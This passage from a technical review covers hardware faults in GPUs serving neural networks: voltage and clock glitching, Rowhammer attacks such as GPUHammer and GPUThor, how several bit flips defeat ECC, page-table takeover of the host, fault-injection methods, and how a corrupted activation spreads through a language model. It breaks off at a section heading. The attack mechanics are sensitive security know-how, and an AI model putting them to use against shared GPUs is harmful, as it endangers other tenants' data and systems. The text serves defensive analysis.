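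The power settings may be the easiest to protect. After similar attacks on its CPUs, Intel added a setting that disables the software interface for changing the voltage, and customers can verify remotely that the interface is disabled. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* suggests the same for GPUs, along with circuits that detect unusual voltages and clock signals. It describes the clock controls of current NVIDIA GPUs as unrestricted, but the Linux driver mentioned earlier already blocked direct control of the core voltage on one GPU. Lightning's results come from three commodity GPUs, so they don't show whether a data-centre model would accept the same settings.

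Locked settings don't stop someone who can touch the board, who in a data centre would most likely be an employee or an intruder. Probes are harder to use there, because a GPU that consumes up to 700 W can't run for long without the cooler that covers it. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* mentions an experiment in which researchers had to remove the heat sink just to measure a GPU's electromagnetic emissions. Small transistors also make lasers harder to use. The experiments that Liu and colleagues cite for single-bit laser faults go down to 45-nanometre chips and report some limitations at that size. Transistors in current GPUs are far smaller, so one spot of light would cover many of them.

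Failed attempts can also expose an attacker. Hommes and colleagues kept their pulses fairly weak because stronger ones caused more resets, and Slooff and colleagues found that glitches could halt their device. On a server, repeated crashes of one GPU would appear in the logs. An operator would probably suspect a defective card rather than an attack, but might still replace the card.

None of these works aimed a voltage, clock, electromagnetic or laser fault at the activations of a large language model on a GPU. The closest evidence comes from Lightning, which produced real faults on GPUs but in image networks, and from Yamamoto and Matsuura, who used software to change the stored activations of language models.

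Like the classifiers on Ordoñez and Yang's FPGA, a language model computes a score for each possible answer in its last layer, in this case for every token in its vocabulary, so an error that raised one score enough could change the next token. But a GPU computes many of these scores in parallel, and a crude fault would probably promote an arbitrary token that looks out of place. To change the meaning of an answer without making it look strange, the attacker would have to promote a plausible token at the right point in the text, which requires much finer control than anyone has shown on a GPU with voltage or clock settings.

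A customer who rents time on a shared GPU usually cannot change its power settings or physically access it, but can still read its memory as often and as fast as the hardware allows, which is all Rowhammer requires.

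## Rowhammer: flipping bits in GPU memory

A DRAM chip stores its bits in rows. To read a cell, it has to open the whole row, copying the row's charge into a buffer and then restoring it. Each opening slightly disturbs the neighbouring rows and makes their cells leak. If a program opens one row often enough before the next refresh, a weak cell nearby can lose so much charge that it reads as the opposite bit. The program only has to read its own memory, so the rules that stop programs from accessing each other's data do not prevent these bit flips.

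Researchers have known about Rowhammer in CPU memory for more than a decade, but GPUs seemed harder to attack. GPU memory takes about four times as long to access, which limits how fast a single thread can hammer, and NVIDIA does not publish which addresses share a row. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) overcame both obstacles on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. They made up for the slow memory by hammering from many threads at once.

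### Refresh, row tracking and ECC

Refresh restores the lost charge, so an attacker has to flip the bit before the next refresh. On the A6000, Lin and colleagues measured about 22 milliseconds between refreshes of the same row. A bank (a block of rows that share a buffer) can open a row roughly 500,000 times in that time. The most sensitive cell they found flipped after 12,300 openings of a nearby row. To protect that cell by refresh alone, the memory would have to refresh about 40 times as often.

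Memory makers therefore added target row refresh, which tracks the rows that programs open most often and refreshes their neighbours early. But the chip can track only a few rows per bank, and an attacker can fill the tracker by opening other rows as decoys. A newer scheme counts the openings of every row, so decoys should not work against it.

ECC can usually repair a flipped bit, and until 2026 that was enough to stop every Rowhammer attack on GPUs. Lin and colleagues assumed that ECC was off, as it is by default on many of these cards. They found that turning ECC on slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 percent and used about 6.5 percent of the memory.

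### One flipped weight

Lin and colleagues hammered four banks of the A6000's memory and found eight flips, at least one in each bank. They used four of the flips to corrupt five image classifiers with FP16 weights. The attacker and the victim took turns on the same GPU, and the attacker had to get the victim's weights stored on a cell already known to be weak. The attacker could do this because a popular memory allocator reuses freed memory predictably.

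Two of the flips changed the top exponent bit of a weight from 0 to 1. In FP16 this multiplies an ordinary number by 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. One such flip reduced ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26 to 0.08 percent, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. The other two flips were in the mantissa and reduced no network's accuracy by more than 0.08 percentage points.

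These figures are the worst of 50 attempts per network, each on a different weight. Averaged over the five networks, the worst relative loss was 20 percent after two attempts and more than 99 percent after eight. A typical flip of the top exponent bit therefore does much less damage than these worst cases, but an attacker needs only a few attempts to find one that causes an almost total loss.

The experiment is weak evidence about activations, because the corrupted value was a weight, which the network reused for every image. The damage was also so obvious that anyone who checked a handful of the network's answers would have seen it. The mantissa flips might have changed some individual answers without being noticed, but the paper reports only overall accuracy.

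### From wrong data to control of the machine

Four more attacks followed in 2026. The table gives the number of flips per gigabyte that *GPUThor* reports for each, scaled up from the average per bank.

| Attack | Card | Flips per GB |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
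| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |

GPUThor came from the same group as GPUHammer. Earlier attacks opened the decoy rows as often as the rows next to the victim's data, while GPUThor directs many more of its accesses at the neighbouring rows, which cause the flips. The paper reports up to 23,500 times more flips than GPUHammer, but that figure compares GPUThor on the A5000 with GPUHammer on the A6000. With both attacks run on the same card, GPUThor produced about 2,600 times as many flips on the A6000 and 143 times as many on the A5000. Its flip rate on the A5000 is close to the highest that researchers have found in DDR4 memory, 550,000 flips per gigabyte.

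GeForge also worked on the RTX 3060, a consumer card. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), it produced 1,171 bit flips on that card and 202 on the A6000.

The 2026 attacks mostly targeted page tables rather than a model's numbers. A page table is a list in GPU memory that maps the addresses a program uses to physical locations. If a bit flip changes a location in the attacker's own table, one of the attacker's addresses can lead to a different part of memory. If that part holds another page table, the attacker can rewrite it and then read or change anything in the GPU's memory.

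GDDRHammer and GeForge extend the attack from the GPU to the host by redirecting the GPU's memory accesses so that they reach the host's memory. This works only if the IOMMU, a circuit that limits which parts of the host's memory a device may use, is off. GPUBreach also works with the IOMMU on. It exploits memory-safety bugs in the NVIDIA driver to gain full control of the host, according to a statement by Gururaj Saileshwar, one of its creators, quoted by The Hacker News (2026).

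Such an attacker no longer needs hardware faults to change an activation, because a program with access to the whole GPU memory can write a new value over a weight, a cached key or a class score. The hardware then computes correct check bits for the new value, so ECC detects no error. The attacker can also choose a small, plausible change, which is very difficult with a flipped bit. This access is probably the most serious consequence of Rowhammer for a model's behaviour, although the only hardware error involved is the flip in the page table.

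With ECC off, GPUThor took 1.1 minutes on the A6000 to find a suitable flip and gain this control, compared with almost 22 hours for GPUHammer's slower hammering.

### How several flips defeat ECC

A denser crop of flips makes it more likely that two or three fall in the same protected word. In a typical SECDED code, every stored bit has its own pattern of check results, with an odd number of 1s. When the hardware reads the word back, it repeats the checks and obtains a result called the syndrome. If bits $a$, $b$ and $c$ have flipped, the syndrome is

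$$s = h_a \oplus h_b \oplus h_c$$

where $h_i$ is the pattern of bit $i$ and $\oplus$ is exclusive-or, which gives 1 wherever an odd number of the patterns have a 1.

Suppose the patterns have four digits. If only the bit with pattern 0111 flips, the syndrome is 0111, and the hardware flips that bit back. If the bit with pattern 1011 flips too, the syndrome is 1100. This has an even number of 1s and matches no bit's pattern, so the hardware reports an error it cannot correct. If the bit with pattern 0001 also flips, the syndrome becomes 1101, which is the pattern of a fourth, undamaged bit. The hardware then flips that bit too, which leaves four wrong bits in the word, and logs a successful correction.

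*GPUThor* reports one such case on an A6000 with ECC on. The same campaign produced 94 uncorrectable errors across four banks, about one an hour. On this card, each such error stops every running program and requires a reset. If a reset takes about 20 minutes, as it did in one cloud system, the attacker could keep the card out of service for more than a fifth of the time. The researchers estimate that the A5000 would have such an error every 20 minutes, but they could not check this because they were unable to turn on ECC on their rented card.

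Silent errors of this kind are rare even under heavy hammering. With ECC off, GPUThor flipped 188,584 bits on the four cards. One byte of NVIDIA's error-correcting code appears to protect 16 bytes of data, and the flips included 387 pairs within that span but only two triples, both on the A5000. An attacker who hammered blindly would therefore cause many detected errors for each silent one. But the researchers found a way to locate dangerous combinations without triggering them, which took about four days on the A6000.

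The estimate of one byte of code per 16 bytes of data is inferred from the errors, because NVIDIA has not disclosed its code. The estimate cannot be quite right if the code is SECDED, because correcting every single flip and detecting every double flip in 16 bytes requires at least nine check bits, and one byte provides eight. Either the real code is arranged differently or a few double flips are also miscorrected, although the campaign recorded none.

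Even when an error is detected, programs already running on the GPU can keep using the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds before the driver stops them. This probably matters little for a neural network, since the program that used a wrong activation would be killed before it could return much to a user. But the delay is long enough for an attack on page tables, and the researchers used it to take control of the host when the IOMMU was off. With the silent triple flip, they took control even when the IOMMU was on.

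### NVIDIA's guidance

In July 2025, after GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised customers to make sure system-level ECC was on. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, the advice covered workstation and data-centre GPUs from the Volta generation to Blackwell. Some Hopper and Blackwell cards also have on-die ECC, which works inside the memory chips and turns on automatically.

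That advice was sound for the attacks known at the time, but it is not sufficient against GPUThor. NVIDIA updated the advice in August 2026, and OSG (2026), a network of research computing centres, passed the new version on to its members. NVIDIA still recommends ECC but no longer presents it as a complete defence, and a driver update alone does not solve the problem. Operators should also turn on the IOMMU, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review which users share a GPU. Where security matters most, NVIDIA recommends its data-centre products.

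NVIDIA says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host. This is consistent with the attack that used detected double flips, which needed the IOMMU to be off, but not with the attack that used a silent triple flip. The triple-flip attack reused GPUBreach's method, which depends on driver bugs that NVIDIA can fix. Neither the IOMMU nor a bug fix would prevent the flips, so a model's weights and activations would still be exposed.

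Monitoring error counts should catch a careless attacker, but *GPUThor* reports that the corrected-error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. The counter also records a miscorrected triple bit flip as an ordinary corrected error.

Separating customers is a stronger defence for their data. Lin and colleagues note that two NVIDIA features prevent their attack on another user's model because neither places different users' data in the same memory bank. Multi-Instance GPU divides the memory between customers, and confidential computing gives each customer at least one whole GPU.

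### Which memory types are vulnerable

The works described here show flips only in GPUs with GDDR6 memory, and not in all of those.

| Memory | GPUs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000, RTX 3060 | Bits flipped |
| GDDR6 | A10, RTX 3080 laptop card, L4, L40 | No flips found |
| GDDR6 | RTX workstation cards of the Ada generation | Reports conflict |
| GDDR6X | RTX 4090 | No flips found |
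| HBM2 and HBM2e | A30, A100 | No flips found |

GDDRHammer and GPUThor report conflicting results for Ada cards. According to TechSpot, researchers from UNC Chapel Hill and Georgia Tech used GDDRHammer to gain control of systems with Ampere and Ada GPUs. GPUThor found no bit flips on any Ada card it tested. The two teams used different hammering methods and may have had memory chips from different manufacturers.

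A GPU's vulnerability to Rowhammer does not depend only on its memory type. GPUThor could not flip any bits in the A10, which belongs to the same generation as the A6000 and also uses GDDR6. The researchers suggest that the row-tracking defence may differ between cards.

For large language models, the HBM result matters most, because the data-centre GPUs that usually serve them use HBM. None of these attacks flipped a bit in HBM on a GPU. However, Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which bits flipped in HBM2 chips on a special test board after about 20,000 openings, not many more than the A6000 needed. The attacks on the A30 and A100 may therefore have failed because those GPUs track rows better, or because on-die ECC hid single flips, rather than because their cells are sturdier.

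The negative results are also fairly weak evidence of safety. On each of the cards without flips, GPUThor hammered rows from only 1 GB of memory, using methods designed for the A4000 to A6000. The A6000 looked nearly safe in 2025, with eight known flips. A year later, a better method found more than 57,000 in four banks. Neither GPUHammer nor GPUThor reports a test of GDDR7 or of HBM3, which the H100 uses. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GPU Security Flaw*, published before GPUThor, described GDDR7 cards as apparently safe from GDDRHammer and GeForge.

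### Weights, activations and the KV cache as targets

An attacker who wants to corrupt a particular value needs it to stay in main memory long enough to be hammered. Knowing the value in advance also helps, because a weak cell usually flips in only one direction, and hammering does nothing if the cell already holds the bit it would flip to. Six of GPUHammer's eight flips were from 0 to 1 and two were from 1 to 0.

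| | Weights | Ordinary activations | KV cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in main memory | Until the model is reloaded | Often less than a millisecond | Seconds to hours |
| What the attacker must know to predict the value | The weights | The weights and the user's input | The weights and the earlier text |
| Answers affected by one flip | Potentially all | Usually one | The rest of a conversation, or every request that shares the text |

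Weights are the easiest target on every count, especially in a model that anyone can download.

Ordinary activations are much harder to corrupt with Rowhammer. GPUThor can open the rows next to its target up to 110,000 times per 32-millisecond refresh period. At that rate, it needs about 3.6 milliseconds to reach the 12,300 openings required to flip the most sensitive A6000 cell. By then a language model has usually run several more layers and overwritten the activation. Many activations never reach main memory, because the next operation reads them from a cache or a register, where Rowhammer cannot disturb them.

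An attacker has more time when programs take turns on a GPU. Lin and colleagues describe schedulers that give each program 250 milliseconds by default. While the attacker's program runs, the victim's program is paused, and any activations it left in main memory stay there for about ten refresh periods. The attacker could flip a bit in one of them during that time. But programs reuse the same memory for successive layers, so the attacker would have little control over which layer's activations were there when the scheduler switched.

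The attacker also doesn't know the activation values, but one bit is predictable. The top exponent bit of any activation with magnitude below 2 is 0, so a cell that flips from 0 to 1 will usually work there whatever the user typed. This flip also causes the largest error, which makes the attack harder to hide.

The KV cache lies between the two, since its values stay in main memory much longer than ordinary activations do. If many requests begin with the same text, an attacker who knows that text and the model can calculate the cached values in advance. Yamamoto and Matsuura's experiments, described earlier, showed that one flipped bit in a shared block of the cache can keep changing answers while leaving them coherent.

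They flipped the bits with software, and the GPU attacks described here targeted weights and page tables instead. A rough calculation suggests that weak cells would not be hard to find on a vulnerable card. A language model with 8 billion parameters typically stores about 128 KB of keys and values per token, or 2 MB for a block of 16 tokens. At GPUThor's rate for the A6000, 2 MB contains roughly 220 cells that can flip when ECC is off. Some of these would not flip in practice, because they already hold the value they would flip to or have no neighbouring row that the attacker could use.

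Access is a bigger obstacle, because the attacker has to run their own program on the GPU that serves the model, which a customer who only sends prompts cannot do. Software that serves language models usually reserves most of a GPU's memory, so there may be little room for another tenant. The GPU also has to be a vulnerable card, and large models mostly run on GPUs with HBM.

With ECC on, the attacker would need three flips in the same 16 bytes, which hold eight cached numbers in BF16. After a miscorrection, up to four bits would be wrong, making a large error more likely than with a single flip. In Yamamoto and Matsuura's tests, only flips at three of a number's 16 bit positions tended to produce incoherent text. If four wrong bits fell at random, there would be about a 56 percent chance of at least one hitting such a position, so an error that the hardware missed might still be obvious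 to a reader.

An attacker who can overcome these obstacles has little reason to target the KV cache, because flipping a bit in a page table can let them deliberately change any part of the GPU's memory, including the cache. Flipping a bit in the cache itself changes only one number, and the attacker has little control over how it changes.

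## What real errors look like, and how well experiments imitate them

Rowhammer flips individual bits in stored numbers, so researchers can imitate it fairly well by flipping a bit in software. Errors that start in a GPU's arithmetic or control circuits are harder to imitate, because one faulty signal can spoil many calculations at once. Many neural network studies nevertheless flip only one random bit in one number.

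### Levels of fault injection

The most detailed experiments simulate the chip's logic gates, or a slightly more abstract description of the circuit called the register-transfer level (RTL). Researchers force one signal to a wrong value and simulate what follows. This is realistic because the error passes through the actual design, including its error checks, but it is extremely slow. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022) estimates that testing one version of a matrix multiplication this way would take 480,000 hours, or about 55 years on one simulator.

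Microarchitectural simulators model a GPU's registers and caches but not its gates, so they run faster than gate-level simulators. Manufacturers rarely publish the internal designs of their newest GPUs, which limits these simulators to older ones (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*).

Instruction-level tools run the program on a real GPU and change the result of a single instruction. The *SASSIFI* tool (Hari, Tsai and colleagues, 2017) can flip one or two bits of the result, or replace it with zero or a random number. It can do this in one thread or in all 32 threads of a warp, the group that executes each instruction together. *NVBitFI* describes a newer NVIDIA tool that adds its code while the program runs, so researchers do not need the program's source code.

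Other tools work on whole tensors. PyTorchFI, for example, changes a layer's activations or weights while the network runs in PyTorch, a widely used software library. This is fast and makes it easy to target a chosen layer, but it skips everything that happens between the fault and the activation. Chai and colleagues flipped bits at the instruction level while six small language models ran on an A100, and traced the causes of 200 silent errors. A number was wrong in 89 percent of them, and an address in the other 11 percent. With a wrong address, the GPU might store a correct number in the wrong place, which flipping a bit in an activation doesn't imitate.

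### What one stuck signal does

The gate-level study by Tung and colleagues gives detailed statistics on the wrong values that permanent faults produce in a data-centre GPU. The researchers ran 63 small programs that each performed additions, multiplications or matrix multiplications on generated numbers. The simulations took over three million hours of simulator time. In the roughly 25,000 silent cases, the researchers found about 600 million wrong values.

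| What the value became | Share of wrong values |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50.68% |
| Another ordinary number | 48.31% |
| NaN or infinity | 1.01% |

Zeros were common mainly because faults in control logic stopped part of the calculation. The memory for the results initially contained zeros, which remained wherever the GPU did not overwrite them. In a running network, that memory might hold activations from an earlier layer, and a skipped calculation could leave those in place, although the study did not test this.

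The type of error depended on which circuit was faulty.

| Faulty circuit | Extent of the damage | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Control logic | Often 20–75% of one processing unit's results | Zeros |
| Caches and other data buffers | Many values | Wrong but ordinary numbers |
| Arithmetic units, including tensor cores | Usually fewer values | Wrong but ordinary numbers; tensor cores also produce more NaNs and infinities |

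Arithmetic units take up most of the chip's area, so a randomly placed defect is more likely to be in one of them. But a single control fault can corrupt far more values, so it adds more to the totals. The table of values therefore does not show that half of all faults produce zeros.

Fewer than 40 percent of the wrong but ordinary numbers differed from the correct value by a single bit. The lowest bits flipped most often and the exponent bits least often, which Tung and colleagues attribute to the simpler logic that handles exponents. Most errors in Omidi and colleagues' undervolted GPU were also in the mantissa.

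The errors also appeared at regular intervals in memory. When the researchers divided the results into blocks of 32, the number of threads in a warp, they found patterns that repeated every 2, 4, 8 or 16 places, depending on the circuit. They suggest this happens because groups of threads share parts of the hardware.

### A control fault compared with a random flip

Suppose a layer produces eight activations in FP16, and a neuron in the next layer adds them up. The table compares one flipped mantissa bit with a control fault that zeroes every second activation.

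| | Activations | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.75, 1.25, 0.5, 1, 1, 0.5, 1.25, 0.75 | 7 |
| One flipped bit | 0.5, 1.25, 0.5, 1, 1, 0.5, 1.25, 0.75 | 6.75 |
| One control fault | 0.75, 0, 0.5, 0, 1, 0, 1.25, 0 | 3.5 |

The flipped bit lowers the sum by about 4 percent, while the control fault halves it. If the same pattern continued through a layer of 4,096 activations, the control fault would zero 2,048 of them, while the flip would still change only one. A permanent fault could do the same damage in every later layer that used the faulty circuit.

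But a random flip can be much worse. If it hit the top exponent bit of the first activation, 0.75 would become 49,152 and the sum would be about 7,000 times too large. A random flip in an FP16 number has a 1 in 16 chance of hitting that bit. The gate-level results suggest that permanent faults affect exponent bits less often than random flips do.

Experiments that flip one random bit can therefore mislead, because they corrupt too few activations and produce enormous errors too often. These two mistakes may partly cancel out, but this isn't guaranteed. The results can also depend heavily on a single bit position. When Chai and colleagues flipped low-order bits in 32-bit registers, fewer than 1 percent of the tests ended in a silent error, compared with up to 24 percent when they flipped the top exponent bit.

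Tung and colleagues propose a more realistic method, in which the experimenter picks a faulty circuit and then draws the type of error, the flipped bits and their spacing from the measured statistics. *LLM-PRISM* comes close to this. It collected more than 6,000 error patterns from an RTL model of the H100, using calculations from real training runs as inputs, and then replayed in software the ones that the hardware's checks had missed. One tensor-core fault damaged 3 × 3 patches of a matrix, flipping the same bit in every wrong value. One fault in the L1 cache corrupted an entire row.

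Even these experiments simplify the errors. They use single-bit flips more often than multi-bit ones, and their settings cover flipped bits but not results that become zero. The two studies also share several authors, so they are not independent evidence about how GPUs fail.

### How much a NaN check would catch

Software that monitors a network often checks only for NaN and infinity. Such a check would miss about 99 percent of the wrong values in the gate-level study.

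The check could still miss fewer than 99 percent of faults, because each silent case contained about 24,000 wrong values on average and a single NaN among them would raise an alarm. However, the NaNs and infinities were spread unevenly, with tensor-core faults producing more of them, so many cases may have contained none. Tung and colleagues report the share of values that were NaN or infinity, but not the share of faults that produced at least one. A very large finite number could also become infinity in a later layer, but programs that perform only one operation cannot show this.

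Their explanation for why these values are rare is also incomplete. They write that a typical number is many bit flips away from NaN or infinity, because all its exponent bits have to become 1. But any number between 1 and 2 needs only one flip, as noted earlier. A network with many activations in that range might produce more NaNs and infinities than the test programs did.

### Would voltage and heat produce the same errors?

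The simulated faults were all signals permanently stuck at 0 or 1, but low voltage, heat and wear more often delay signals. Tung and colleagues argue that a delayed signal would pass through the same gates as a stuck one and so produce a similar pattern of errors. This is plausible for a single weak path, but they did not test it because commercial simulators generally don't support more detailed fault models.

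Real timing errors probably differ from the faults the study injected. A late signal leaves an old or half-finished value, so it usually causes an error only when the signal was supposed to change. Timing errors start in the slowest paths, whereas the study spread its faults across all the logic. Low voltage also slows a whole region of the chip, so several paths could fail together.

The stuck signals mostly flipped the low bits of 32-bit integers, while the late signals that Xie and colleagues simulated mostly flipped the high bits of integer totals. The two kinds of fault can therefore produce different errors, so the gate-level study's proportions of zeros, ordinary numbers and NaNs may not hold for an undervolted or overheated GPU.

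It is also uncertain how well the simulation represents real permanent defects. In Alibaba's defective CPUs, 72 to 98 percent of the bit flips affected a single bit, which Tung and colleagues present as a difference between CPUs and GPUs. But the CPUs had real defects while the GPU faults were simulated, so the contrast could also come from the simplified fault model. Comparing the simulated bit patterns with those from GPUs with known defects would help separate these explanations.

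The simulated GPU was also much smaller than an H100, with two processing units instead of 132. If work were spread evenly, a fault that ruined all the work of one unit would corrupt half the results on the simulated GPU but less than 1 percent on an H100. The study also did not run a neural network, so it cannot show how often these errors would change a network's answer.

### Neutron-beam tests

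A beam test uses a real chip, so researchers do not have to guess what a fault looks like. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues exposed two older data-centre GPUs, the K40 and the V100, to neutrons while they ran matrix multiplications and image networks. The total exposure equalled more than 380,000 years of normal operation. The researchers kept the error rate below one per 1,000 runs, so that two particles were unlikely to affect the same run.

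Most errors in the matrix multiplications affected more than one result, although each error came from a single particle. Some errors formed a line along a row or column, and others filled a rectangle. The researchers attribute the rectangles to faults in the circuits that schedule and synchronise threads. ECC removed many of the single and line errors but not the rectangles. In YOLOv1, a network that detects objects in images, 8 percent of silent errors changed the detected objects with ECC off, compared with 61 percent with ECC on. The share rose because ECC mainly removed errors that would not have changed the detected objects.

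The researchers then tried to reproduce these errors with a modified version of NVBitFI. In matrix multiplications, a single flipped bit always corrupted only one result, never a line or a rectangle of them, so they added faults that replaced a result in all 32 threads of a warp with zeros or random numbers. On YOLOv3, a newer detector, a mix of fault types caused critical errors (those that changed the detected objects) about as often as the beam did. Injecting only single-bit flips underestimated this rate by a factor of 3.5 in FP16 and 8.7 in FP32.

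Random numbers did much more damage than zeros. Zeroing a result across a warp changed YOLOv3's output in only 4 percent of the FP32 tests and 14 percent of the FP16 tests. The zeros in the gate-level study, though common, may therefore do relatively little harm, at least in networks like YOLOv3.

The close match with the beam is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers do not report measuring how often each fault type occurs in the chip, so the right mix is uncertain. They also injected faults only on images where the beam had already caused critical errors, which may have been unusually easy to disturb. The comparison between single flips and the mix is more reliable because both used the same images.

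Neutron strikes also cause brief errors in random places, unlike the errors from a slow or worn circuit. The beam results show that one physical fault can spread across many activations, but they don't show which activations low voltage or heat would corrupt.

### Comparing the levels

Because a beam test shows only the final output and an injection experiment assumes that a fault has already happened, Hari, Rech and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model*, combined the two. They used a beam to measure how often particles corrupt each type of instruction, and SASSIFI to measure how often such an error goes on to corrupt the program's output. In slightly simplified notation, the rate of silent errors is

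$$R = s \sum_{n} f_n \sum_{m} p_{nm}\,q_{nm}$$

where $f_n$ is the fraction of instructions of type $n$, $p_{nm}$ is the rate at which strikes cause error pattern $m$ in them, and $q_{nm}$ is the probability that this pattern silently corrupts the output. The factor $s$ accounts for how quickly the GPU issues instructions. Hari and colleagues found that using only one of the two measurements overestimated the rates and could give different trends between programs.

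The same formula could be used for voltage or heat if someone measured $p_{nm}$ on a stressed GPU. Omidi and colleagues' counts of flipped bits are a start, but they cover one operation on one card.

Injection experiments can also disagree with each other. *GPU Reliability Assessment* (Yang, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 general computing programs with NVBitFI and with a simulator that flips bits in registers and caches. The simulations took 1,258 machine-days, compared with 10 for NVBitFI. The two methods disagreed about which program was more vulnerable in 23 of 55 pairs, or 42 percent, while random guessing would produce disagreement in about 50 percent. For one program, NVBitFI found silent errors in 74 percent of tests, while the simulator found very few. Such gaps arise partly because a bit flip in real storage often hits data the program no longer needs, whereas NVBitFI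 always changes a result that an instruction has just produced.

Yang and colleagues treat the simulator's results as the truth, but their simulations covered only storage without ECC. They left out the arithmetic and control circuits, which are the less protected parts of a data-centre GPU.

They also defend the use of single-bit flips, arguing that a particle that flips several bits usually hits neighbouring cells of the same memory. This is compatible with the gate-level results, because their simulator flips one bit in the hardware and then calculates how many numbers go wrong. It is questionable, though, to flip one bit in an activation and treat that as the whole effect of a hardware fault. This is often realistic for a number stored in memory without ECC, so Yamamoto and Matsuura's single flips in the KV cache imitate Rowhammer reasonably well. For a defective tensor core or scheduler,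 the same experiment could give a very inaccurate estimate of the damage.

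## How a wrong activation changes a model's output

Each calculation that uses a wrong activation can shrink the error, pass it on or spread it to other activations. The effect depends on the error's size and direction and on where in the network it starts.

### Rectifiers, saturation and pooling

ReLU removes large negative errors but passes on large positive ones unchanged. Many language models use SiLU, a smooth version of ReLU that treats large numbers almost the same way. The older sigmoid function limits errors in both directions because its output always stays between 0 and 1.

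Average pooling over four values divides an error in one of them by four. Max pooling keeps only the largest of the four, so it often hides the error when a value has wrongly become small, but it always passes on a value that has wrongly become huge.

Networks therefore tend to tolerate errors that shrink an activation better than errors that enlarge it. This fits the YOLOv3 tests described earlier, in which zeros did much less damage than random numbers.

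### Normalisation

Language models rescale each token's activations before each main calculation, to keep the numbers in a suitable range. A common method, root-mean-square normalisation, divides every value in the token's vector by the typical size of all of them:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j^2}}$$

Real models also multiply each result by a learned weight, which the example below leaves out. The example starts with the vector (0.75, −1, 0.5, −0.5) and flips one bit of the first value in FP16.

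| Bit flipped | First value becomes | Vector after normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 1.044, −1.393, 0.696, −0.696 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.7505 | 1.045, −1.392, 0.696, −0.696 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.5 | 0.756, −1.512, 0.756, −0.756 |
| Top exponent bit | 49,152 | 2.0, −0.00004, 0.00002, −0.00002 |

Flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes almost nothing, and even flipping the highest one leaves a vector that resembles the original. When the top exponent bit flips, normalisation reduces the resulting 49,152 to 2.0, an ordinary value. But it also pushes the other three values almost to zero, which removes most of the information in the vector.

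A normalised value can't exceed the square root of the number of values in its vector, which is 2 for the four values in the example and 64 for a vector of 4,096. If the other values in the longer vector were typically as large as those in the example, they would shrink about a thousandfold.

In BF16, the same flip produces $2.6 \times 10^{38}$. Its square is too large even for FP32, so the sum in the formula becomes infinity. Dividing by infinity gives zero, so typical software would output a vector of zeros, without any NaN to reveal the fault.

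### Residual connections

Most language models normalise only a copy of the vector. They feed this copy into a calculation $F$, such as attention, and add the result to the original:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + F(\text{norm}(x))$$

This addition, called a residual connection, protects the model from moderate errors inside $F$, because the original $x$ bypasses the faulty calculation. *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* tests this protection by deleting or swapping whole layers without retraining. The models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original accuracy at predicting the next token, and changes to the middle layers did the least harm.

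But a residual connection also preserves a very large error. If 49,152 enters $x$ itself, it stays there and shrinks the other values every time the model normalises the vector, including just before it computes the final scores.

### Attention and the choice of token

Attention lets a token use information from earlier tokens, so it can also spread their errors. The model compares the current token's query vector with the key of each earlier token $j$ to get a score $s_j$. It then turns the scores into weights and adds up the tokens' value vectors $v_j$:

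$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j w_j v_j$$

The weights always add up to 1, which limits the effect of a wrong key. A huge error in a key can push that token's weight close to 0, or close to 1, leaving almost no weight for the other tokens, depending on the sign of the matching number in the query. The formula does not limit the effect of a wrong number in $v_j$, which is multiplied by $w_j$ and added to the output.

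With greedy decoding, which most of these experiments use, the model picks the token with the highest score at each step. If the two best tokens score 8.0 and 7.2, an error changes the choice only if it closes the 0.8 gap or lifts a third token above both. Otherwise, that step produces the correct token, although wrong keys and values may remain in the KV cache. If the choice changes, the wrong token becomes part of the input for later steps.

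### Early evidence from image networks

Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, flipped single bits in the weights of 19 image classifiers. In nearly all of them, 40 to 50 percent of the weights had at least one bit that, when flipped, lowered accuracy by more than a tenth of its original value. These bits were mainly in the exponent. If only the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight can do this much damage, a random flip has about a 1 in 64 chance of doing so.

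The share of vulnerable weights is close to half because of ReLU. A positive weight that becomes huge tends to produce huge positive activations, which ReLU lets through, but when a negative weight becomes hugely negative, ReLU sets the resulting activations to zero. In one small digit classifier, replacing ReLU with PReLU, which lets negative values through, raised the share of vulnerable weights from 50 to 99 percent.

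Capping the activations at 6 with ReLU6 had the opposite effect, reducing the share in AlexNet from 47 to 3 percent. Batch normalisation did not help, probably because it normally uses fixed averages from training during image classification. Unlike root-mean-square normalisation, it doesn't rescale a vector by its current size.

Hong and colleagues corrupted weights and saw the effect on activations only indirectly. Their results still show that the function applied after a calculation can determine whether an error persists.

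### Where language models absorb errors

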